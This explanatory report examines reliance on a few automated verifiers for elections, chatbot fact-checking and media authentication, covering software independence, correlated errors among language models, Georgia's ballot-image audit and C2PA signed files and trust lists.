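# Relying on a few AI systems to verify elections and authenticate content

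## What is being delegated, and what makes a second check independent

Verification means establishing whether a picture is authentic, a claim is true or officials counted the votes correctly. Few people can do this themselves, so they rely on verifiers: people, organisations or systems whose verdicts others accept. Until recently, verifiers were mostly picture editors, fact-checkers and election workers, who worked for many employers and used somewhat different methods. Software now does a growing share of the work, and the verdicts often come from a few models, companies or certificate issuers. This is fast and cheap, but one mistake, or one owner with a stake in the outcome, can affect a very large number of verdicts.

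### The three tasks

A newspaper's picture desk traditionally authenticated a photograph by calling the photographer, comparing the picture with others from the same scene and, in hard cases, hiring a forensic examiner. Since 7 October 2026, anyone can instead upload a picture, video or audio file to Google's SynthID Detector, which the company announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). The site looks for a watermark, a signal that an AI generator places in its output for a matching detector to find. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), it reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. This check is narrower than the picture desk's. A mark is very strong evidence that AI made or edited the file, but a file without one may be a real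 photograph or come from a generator that adds no mark.

In the past, a journalist at an outlet such as PolitiFact would spend hours or days checking a politician's statement, then publish a rating with the sources. On the social network X, a reader can now type "@grok is this true?" under a post, and Grok, the platform's chatbot, usually replies within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025.

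Election workers traditionally check a vote count by counting paper ballots by hand. Georgia still does some of that, but it also hires a company, Enhanced Voting, whose software reads an image of every ballot. Most Georgians vote on a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints their choices on paper as text and as a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code and saves an image of the sheet. The audit software then reads the printed text in the image, adds up its own totals and compares them with the official ones. The company processed 2,081,900 images from the May 2026 primary this way, according to *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026). The software sent 23,655 of them, or 1.14%, to people for review, and the audit confirmed the winners of all 1,785 contests.

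### Where the few can be

Counting brand names is a poor way to count verifiers, because several products can run on one model and one vendor can own many models. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of fifteen language models from only four companies on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated.

Models from rival companies may still consult the same sources. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has put claims to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own articles on those claims, partly to learn how much the articles change the answers. The chatbots made multiple errors, including telling users that a fake council poster was official. If chatbots do well on a claim only after a fact-checker has written about it, ten chatbots reading the same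 article provide only one independent check.

Content Credentials are signed records of where a media file came from and how it was changed, under a standard called C2PA. A viewer's software accepts the signature only if it trusts the issuer of the signer's certificate. Many cameras and editing programs can therefore depend on a few issuers, which may be the bottleneck for signed files.

Georgia's audit also depends on the scanners of the voting system it is checking, because they produce every image it uses. A different company, Liberty Vote, supplies that system. On three ballots in May, the scanner saved the back of the sheet as a blank page although the voter's choices continued there, so the audit software could not read those choices.

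Google and OpenAI are competitors, but their checks on OpenAI's images can depend on the same watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that the company marks its images and supported audio with Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark and offers its own public checking tool. OpenAI says the tool looks for C2PA data as well as the watermark. Someone who checks an OpenAI image on both companies' sites gets two answers. If the C2PA data is gone, as often happens when people share screenshots, both answers depend on the SynthID watermark, and anyone who removes it defeats both checks.

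### Software independence

Researchers on voting have worked out with particular care what a second check has to be independent of. Their problem was the paperless touchscreen machine, which many American counties bought after 2002 and which kept votes only in its own memory. If its program was wrong, the recount was wrong too, because it relied on the same program. More generally, *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) describes computers as good at counting but bad at producing evidence that they counted correctly.

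*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes that voting systems be software independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may still fail, and may even name the wrong winner at first, but there must be a way to detect the error from outside the software.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, proposes a thought experiment to test whether a voting system depends on its software. An adversary can secretly replace any program in the system with one of their own. If the adversary can then rig the election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. When voters fill in paper ballots by hand, the adversary can make the scanner report anything, but a hand count of the paper will contradict any false result.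 Rivest calls a system strongly software independent if officials can both detect a wrong outcome and correct it without rerunning the election, as they can when the paper survives. He also considers having two vendors' systems record the votes side by side, but thinks this unlikely to help because both records would still depend on software.

Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, turned the definition into mathematics. Write P[S] for the voting system with correct software S, P[S′] for the same system with altered software, v for the votes, and *a* for an audit that fails an election only when the outcome is wrong. The system is software independent for v and *a* if, for every alteration S′, at least one of these conditions holds:

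- every run of P[S′] on v gives a result that P[S] could also have given;
- some run of P[S′] on v fails the audit.

This guarantee is weak because an altered program could produce the wrong winner in a thousand possible runs and fail the audit in only one of them. The stronger version requires every run to give a correct result or fail the audit.

The notation also shows that software independence is relative to a set of available audits. Jamroga and colleagues don't count an audit as available if the law does not provide for it or nobody can afford it. Rivest had been more lenient, counting a system as software independent if its design made an audit possible, whether or not anyone carried one out. Jamroga and colleagues insist on distinguishing a system that people can verify from an election that people have verified.

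Researchers disagree more sharply about machines like Georgia's, which are touchscreens that print a paper ballot. Rivest counted such machines as software independent, assuming that enough voters read the printout to catch a machine that prints the wrong name. Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check the printout, and they group these ballot-marking devices with paperless machines as equipment whose code everyone has to trust. Over 97% of Georgia's ballots in May and June 2026 came from such devices. If voters don't read their printed ballots, even a perfect hand count of the paper would not reveal that a touchscreen had printed the wrong name.

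Even a paper system cannot produce convincing evidence unless officials keep the paper complete and intact, as Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) note in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) makes the broader point that every chain of evidence rests on some assumption, and *SOBA* (2011) extends the idea from software to hardware and election staff. So it makes little sense to call a check independent without saying what it is independent of. Georgia's image audit is independent of the program that reads QR codes and the program that adds up the totals, but depends on the scanner. A hand count is independent of the scanner but depends on whoever guarded the boxes of ballots.

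The other two tasks have no close equivalent of the paper ballot, a record that both sides accept in advance as decisive. For a claim, the nearest substitute is a source that the reader can open. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify Grok's answers from early 2026. They found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without evidence. For most answers, the reader must therefore trust Grok or redo the research. Someone who doubts a watermark detector can run it again, but like a paperless recount, this only repeats the original check. Georgia's election audit is easier to check independently. The Atlanta newspaper AJC reported of the 2024 audit that the state puts its ballot images online for public review, so a sceptic can read them without Enhanced Voting's software and has to trust only that the images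 match the paper ballots.

### The worry, premise by premise

The case against relying on a few automated verifiers combines four claims:

1. Verifiers that share a layer make the same mistakes.
2. A few verifiers are easier to capture than many, capture being control of the verdicts by an owner, government, vendor or faction with a stake in them.
3. A verdict that the losing side cannot check will not settle a dispute.
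4. When people stop doing the work, they lose the ability to correct the software.

Shared mistakes and capture can each make a verdict wrong, and lost skill might keep it wrong. The claim about disputes differs because it applies even when the verdict is right. Software independence helps against both mistakes and capture, since a hand count exposes a false total whether a bug or a bribe produced it, but only while there are people able to do the count.

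A second checker catches the first one's mistakes only when it doesn't share them. Suppose two checkers are each wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1% of items, and comparing them exposes nearly all the other errors. If they fail on the same items, both are wrong on the full 10% and the second checker adds nothing. Telling these cases apart requires an item-by-item record of errors against a trusted answer key, which researchers have begun to compile for language models. The rate of agreement alone is weak evidence of whether errors are shared. Wack and Warren found that, among the verdicts it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, but two accurate checkers would agree about that often too.

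In 2024, Grok gave users false information about ballot deadlines, and officials from five states complained. X then changed the chatbot to direct election questions to the government site Vote.gov, as The Fulcrum's *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model* recounts. The change was an improvement, but one company made it for every user, and an owner with worse motives would have had the same power. Documented cases of distorted verdicts would strengthen the concern that owners or governments could capture these systems. The concern would be weaker if outsiders reliably noticed such changes and users could easily switch systems, and weaker still if small verifiers turned out to be easier to pressure than large ones. That last possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because a county clerk may be easier to pressure than a large company.

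Georgia complicates the claim that checkable verdicts help settle disputes. In May 2026 the state checked its primary twice, once by hand against the paper ballots and once with Enhanced Voting's software, and both audits confirmed the results. *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (Groves, 2026) reports that in October the executive director of the State Election Board still asked the administration to examine the voting machines and prohibit the counting of QR codes. *Georgia election 2026* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports that after the November midterms the state announced a record 20 risk-limiting audits, which are hand checks of randomly sampled ballots with a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The claim would gain support if losing sides accepted checkable verdicts more often than uncheckable ones. The October request suggests that checkable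 evidence is not enough to end an argument, although part of the dispute was over a design in which the scanner counts a code that voters cannot read.

Evidence that people are losing the ability to correct the software would have to show a decline, such as hand counts becoming slower or less accurate after the software arrived, or procedures and budgets lapsing. Low capacity does not prove a decline, because capacity was already low. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) reported that nearly half of American election offices had at most one full-time employee. As of 2022, 42 states required some audit after an election, but only 33 of them required workers to examine sample ballots by hand rather than with another machine. The claim that people are losing this ability would be weaker if offices used the time that software saves to keep their staff in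 practice.

### The case for concentration

The strongest argument for a few large verifiers is that the realistic alternative is often no check at all. X's older system, Community Notes, lets users write and rate short notes that add context to posts. Wack and Warren found that only 968 of 29,294 posts users had asked Grok about carried a displayed note. Grok answered 30,390 queries about the same posts. Hand audits of elections are also selective. News From The States' *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026) explains that Georgia's normally covers one race. The image audit covered every contest down to the municipal ones, and all 159 counties finished it within the sixteen days before the state certified the May result. The cost is also modest, since Enhanced Voting won a $1.5 million contract for the 2024 audit of about 5.3 million ballot images, or roughly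 28 cents each.

A single system also applies a single standard. In May, 74 discrepancies on Georgia's hand-marked ballots arose because county reviewers interpreted voters' marks differently from the original count, as one would expect when many people judge faint or stray marks. For media, a shared watermark means users don't have to guess which company's checker to try.

Finally, testers can concentrate on one system, and a weakness they find in one place becomes known everywhere the system is used. Enhanced Voting has processed nearly 10 million printed ballots over four Georgia elections. The long ballots of May 2026 exposed scanning and printing faults that shorter ones may have hidden, and the share of ballots needing human review rose from 0.09% in 2025 to 1.14%. In 2008, Rivest doubted that election offices could ever afford thorough enough testing. Jamroga and colleagues add that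 somebody must also show that every machine on election day is running the program that passed, a problem cheaper testing would not solve.

Wilson and colleagues at Enhanced Voting recommend that Georgia pair audits against the paper ballots with the image audit. They describe the paper audits as essential for software independence, but hand counting as too slow and error-prone to cover everything.

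## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Enhanced Voting's advice to pair its image audit with a check of the paper rests on the old engineering idea that two systems built differently will seldom fail in the same place. Engineers applied this idea to software through N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. By the mid-1980s, a pair of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used another pair for its signals around Gothenburg.

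### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such failures are unrelated. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine a specification for a small anti-missile program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine, on one million random cases. They compared the output with that of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

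Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

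One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times. The programmers had independently misunderstood the same things. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases once the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of these shared mistakes.

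Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later modelled this effect formally and concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce it.

The experiment used one small problem, and no program was longer than 1,004 lines. When supporters of N-version programming attacked the result, the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent and had never claimed that the method was useless. Since no more than eight programs ever failed together, a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. But real systems tend to have two or three versions, and with three, two shared failures are enough to outvote the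 correct version.

### When everyone picks the best tool

The students' programs overlapped by accident. Organisations can also create overlap when each sensibly chooses the most accurate tool on the market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) worked out what can happen when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call monoculture.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or buy one from an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. If both buy, they get the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better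 by buying, whatever the other does, but the two hires would be worth more in total if both firms used their own staff's rankings.

The conditions are:

- **Preference for the first position.** Draw two rankings, π and σ, independently and with equal accuracy. If their top candidates differ, the top candidate in π is better on average than the second candidate in π. In symbols, E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.
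- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that chooses second gets a better candidate, on average, if the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking.

The first condition means, in effect, that a second ranking is worth having. A firm that chooses second from the shared list has to take whoever is ranked second, even if the ranking is wrong. A fresh ranking of equal accuracy might have put someone better first.

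Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates whose scores carry Gaussian or Laplacian noise. They don't hold everywhere. In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and with Laplacian noise and fifteen candidates it can help. The losses may also be modest. In one worked example with three candidates, the two firms together lose about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare.

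The theorem does not apply directly to verification, because newsrooms, unlike firms competing to hire the same person, can all reach the right verdict on the same photograph. If every newsroom switches to the same, more accurate tool, the average verdict improves. But the newsrooms will disagree less, and disagreement is often how someone discovers that a verdict is wrong. The incentive to switch still applies, because a newsroom gains little by keeping a less accurate tool just to be different. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such losses are hard to notice because no sudden failure draws attention to them.

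### How much a panel of checkers is worth

A standard formula converts a group of correlated checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose N checkers each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and a reader averages the estimates. Every checker's error has variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of the average then has variance

(s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

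Averaging M independent checkers would give s²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checkers:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

A panel of N checkers is equivalent to N independent checkers if the correlation r between their errors is 0, and to one checker if r is 1. As N grows, the equivalent number of independent checkers, M, approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two independent checkers.

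The formula concerns averages. The chance that a majority vote is wrong also depends on how the errors cluster. Take five checkers, each wrong on 10% of true-or-false claims. If they err independently, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

Suppose five models are each wrong 10% of the time. With probability 0.6 they all give the same answer, right or wrong, as if they had all believed the same article, and otherwise they err independently. The majority is then wrong 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.86% ≈ 6.3% of the time, about seven times the 0.86% expected if errors were always independent. The effect on unanimous verdicts is even larger, since they are wrong about 7% of the time, compared with about once in 59,000 times with independent errors.

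Checkers' errors can overlap just as much when the checkers share nothing. Suppose one claim in ten is hard. Each of the five checkers gets 80% of the hard claims and 2.2% of the others wrong, and they err independently on any given claim. Each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, and the correlation is again about 0.6, but the majority is now wrong 9.4% of the time, almost as often as a single checker.

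| Five checkers, each wrong 10% of the time | Correlation | Effective number | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 0 | 5 | 0.86% |
| One shared draw with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| One claim in ten is hard for all | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9.4% |

### Measurements on language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement so far. Kim and colleagues analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

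When two models both missed a question on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

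Two models' errors overlapped more when they shared a developer, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also overlapped more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining mistakes matched, even after allowing for the other factors. So although better models make fewer errors, a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

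These percentages cannot be used directly in the formula for the effective number. On a true-or-false claim, two checkers that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant figure is how often both are wrong at once. Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade others in place of an answer key, and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it shared the mistake. A company that tests its fact-checking model against another model's verdicts can therefore get an inflated score.

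*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports how closely the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched when they gave probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the models' correlation almost unchanged. Part of that correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. By this measure, two forecasters who always say 50% have identical errors even though they share no false belief. Spiro also found no sign that the models' errors had spread into Metaculus users' forecasts, but his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one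 he estimated.

Running more copies of the same model adds very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% achieved by one copy working alone. Going from five copies to forty changed almost nothing.

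Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or a scoring model prefer. They compared versions of Tulu 3, a family of open models, from before and after this step. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one nearly nine times larger. Preference training is standard for commercial chatbots, so the finding probably matters beyond these models, but the experiment covered only two-option questions and no model above 70 billion parameters. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate the correlation, since it consists of questions that many people, and therefore much of the training text, get wrong.

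### Shared flaws or hard questions?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that all such measurements depend on what the analyst counts as independence. Their objection carries weight partly because Manish Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem and Nikhil Garg co-wrote the study of 349 models.

The simplest baseline for agreement uses only accuracy. Two independent checkers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ should agree on p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of true-or-false items, or 82% if both are right 90% of the time. Grok and Perplexity agree about that often on X. But this baseline treats every question as equally hard. If two models both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, they will agree more than 82% of the time even if they have nothing else in common.

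Jo and colleagues therefore accounted for question difficulty, using a statistical model from educational testing. The probability that AI model j answers question i correctly becomes Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where θⱼ is the AI model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly ability affects the chance of a correct answer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When they reran the comparison on the same two leaderboards, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

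They also showed that the result depends on which models the analyst includes. They trained 57 programs, 40 of them random forests (a standard method that combines many decision trees), to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they analysed the forests alone, the forests did not look correlated at all, because the analysis treated every shared mistake as a sign that the question was hard. The overlap among the forests appeared only after they added other kinds of program, which got some of those questions right. OpenAI's models on Helm behaved the same way. Jo and colleagues proved that, in the extreme, any pattern of right and wrong answers can look independent if the baseline contains enough hidden variables.

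So the objection does not show that models fail independently. On Hugging Face, a cluster of related errors remained after the correction, and it matched who had built the models rather than the subject of the questions. Jo and colleagues consider the question undecided for HELM, because the models there may be too similar for the method to settle it.

The objection also doesn't change the risk for someone who relies on a majority vote. In the last row of the table above, the five checkers share no flaw except that the same claims are hard for all of them. They would count as independent under the corrected baseline, yet the majority is still wrong 9.4% of the time. The objection does matter for choosing a remedy. If models overlap because they share a developer or training data, buying from a different company should help. If certain claims are hard for every model, a sixth model will probably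 miss them, and the checker needs another kind of evidence, such as a phone call to the photographer.

### What can reduce the overlap

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far a developer can minimise the chance that several classifiers built from one dataset are all wrong about the same item. This is the right target if a person reviews every disagreement, because one dissenting classifier is then enough to prompt a review, but it is less informative about majority votes.

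The most direct way to keep classifiers from making the same mistakes is to train each one on separate data. If one classifier is wrong about an item with probability q, then t classifiers trained this way are all wrong about it with probability qᵗ. With q = 20% and three classifiers, that is 0.8%, but this requires three times as much data.

Rerunning the same training on the same data is cheaper and sometimes works, depending on why the classifier fails. Training usually involves random choices, and if an unlucky choice caused the error, a new run may avoid it. An algorithm is called replicable if it usually produces the same classifier from different samples when the random choices are held fixed. Cohen and colleagues proved that for replicable algorithms, the chance that all the runs fail together shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

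Rerunning will not fix a mistake caused by a gap in the training data. If the training sample happens to contain no photographs of a certain type, every classifier built from it may misjudge that type. When the type makes up a share p of all photographs, a sample of 1/p photographs has about a 37% chance of missing it, and cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the need for this kind of extra data. A detector company could therefore report excellent overall accuracy while several of its products failed on pictures from the same rare camera.

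Begin and colleagues tried some practical remedies in their prediction market. Mixing Llama with Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lowered the correlation to 0.40, making ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making the copies' answers more random had about the same effect but reduced accuracy by 4.4%. Even with these improvements, a panel of ten is equivalent to fewer than three independent forecasters. None of the remedies would help if every checker had to use the same bad input, such as a faulty image from the scanner that serves both Georgia's count and its software audit.

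### Chatbots on the news and on voting rules

Chatbots that search the web often draw on the same news. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, anonymous accounts on X claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown military aid to Iran, citing a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24. *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* (Lin, 2025) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, checked the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Flightradar24 explained that the screenshot showed an estimated route, drawn after the site had lost the plane's data.

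On 20 June, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed such flights. Six repeated the claim as fact: DeepSeek, Meta's chatbot, Gemini, Mistral, Pi and You.com. These come from six companies in several countries, so a common developer cannot explain the error, but a common source might. Three days earlier, the British newspaper *The Telegraph* had reported the claim, and other outlets picked it up and filled the search results with it. A reader who consulted three of the 11 chatbots at random and took the majority answer would have had a 58% chance of being wrong, compared with 55% from asking just one, because voting makes errors more likely when most of the checkers are wrong.

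NewsGuard chose this single claim because it was spreading, so the result doesn't show how often chatbots fail together. Other tests had different results. When NPR (2025), the American public broadcaster, showed chatbots an image supposedly from the same war, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that it was not from the conflict but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude said that it could not authenticate the image. When a user consults several chatbots, an abstention is useful because it signals that the user should look further. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of them rejected the premise, and Gemini traced the story to a Russian disinformation campaign. The chatbots may again have agreed because they found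 the same reporting, which in this case was correct.

Questions about voting rules produced much less uniform results. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a study of seven products before the November 2026 midterms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information. In 5.9%, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

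Some models made far more errors than others. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers on voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors in the whole sample. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers ask different questions and define errors differently. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual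 error. Gardner gives 5.1% for clear factual errors across all types of question.

Such large differences in error rates limit how strongly the products' errors can be correlated. Even if Claude had missed every question that ChatGPT missed, the correlation between their errors would be only about 0.47, because Claude would also have been wrong many times when ChatGPT was right. But even when errors are uncorrelated, a majority vote can be wrong more often than the best product alone. If Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT erred independently at the rates Gardner reports, a majority vote among the three would be wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with 10% for ChatGPT alone.

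## Signed files, watermarks and deepfake detectors

Asking more chatbots about a picture adds little if none of them has evidence of where it came from. Camera makers, AI companies and platforms are building two sources of that evidence, a signed record attached to the file and a watermark in the picture. When a file has neither, people often use a detector, a classifier that estimates from the content alone whether media is synthetic or altered.

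### One photograph, from camera to phone

A photographer might photograph a queue outside a polling station with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. Before the assignment, the camera needs a certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches for the camera's cryptographic key. Nikon's customers requested certificates through the company's cloud service and loaded them onto their cameras. In May 2026, Canon announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds time-stamps and checks a file's history (Canon, 2026).

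When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a manifest, a list of statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. It also computes a hash, a short number that comes out differently if anyone changes the picture at all. The camera then signs the manifest, including the hash, with a private key that should never leave the device. Anyone can use the matching public key in the certificate to confirm the signature, but not to make a new one.

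At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture and lightens the shadows. The picture no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing program writes a second manifest with its own hash and signature. This manifest lists the edits and keeps the camera's manifest as history. Only the last manifest in a file, which C2PA calls the active manifest, can be matched against the current picture. A reader who wants to know how the picture changed after it left the camera has to trust the editing program's list of edits.

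The newspaper then posts the picture on a social network. If the platform keeps the manifest, its software can make three checks, which Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, set out:

1. The file contains a signed manifest.
2. The signature is valid, and the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on a trust list.
3. The hash in the manifest equals the hash of the file.

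If all three succeed, the platform can show a label that readers open to see the picture's history.

A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone signed it with a particular key. It does not prove that the queue was at that polling station or that nobody staged it. A camera pointed at a high-quality screen will sign its photograph of the screen like any other. (A signature on a ballot image would have the same limits, showing that nobody altered the image after the scan but not that the scanner worked.)

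The signature also doesn't necessarily identify the photographer. Quinn (2025), who heads the news-industry standards body IPTC, explains that C2PA removed all references to personal and organisational identity from its core standard in January 2024. A separate group now handles identity. IPTC keeps its own list of verified publishers' certificates, including those of Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, but each maker of checking software decides whether to use such lists.

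The statements in a manifest are also only as reliable as the device that wrote them. An AI company can sign its pictures in a guarded data centre, but a camera is in the hands of its owner, who may be the attacker. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras cannot support high-confidence results without a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that even the owner can't tamper with. So synthetic pictures may end up with more reliable manifests than photographs from places with no internet connection, where proof can matter most.

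### Who decides whose signature counts

Anyone can generate a key and sign a file with it, so software that checks signatures needs a list of trusted issuers. C2PA keeps that list. The companies on it, called certificate authorities, issue certificates to approved cameras and programs. *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025) announced one authority's addition to the list in September 2025, and DigiCert (2025) describes itself as one of the first authorities on it. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), the list was internal and unofficial until recently.

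A company that wants approval for a camera or program signs a legal agreement with C2PA and documents how the product stores its keys and resists abuse. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels, which the issuer records in the certificate. According to Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk on the programme, participants at first only had to assert that they met the requirements, because audits would have delayed the launch.

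All software that follows the standard must recognise C2PA's list, although developers can add other issuers. C2PA can therefore cut off a careless issuer almost everywhere. That power also gives anyone who wants to discredit a particular group of cameras a reason to put pressure on C2PA. Companies with a stake in its decisions already help to run it. Meta, which makes image generators and owns Instagram, sits on its steering committee, and TikTok joined in July 2026, as The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports.

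A genuine file can also fail verification because two tools use different trust lists. C2PA froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* notes that C2PA's public Verify tool still relied on it. A picture from a camera that only the new list covers could pass in a tool that uses that list and come up as unrecognised in Verify.

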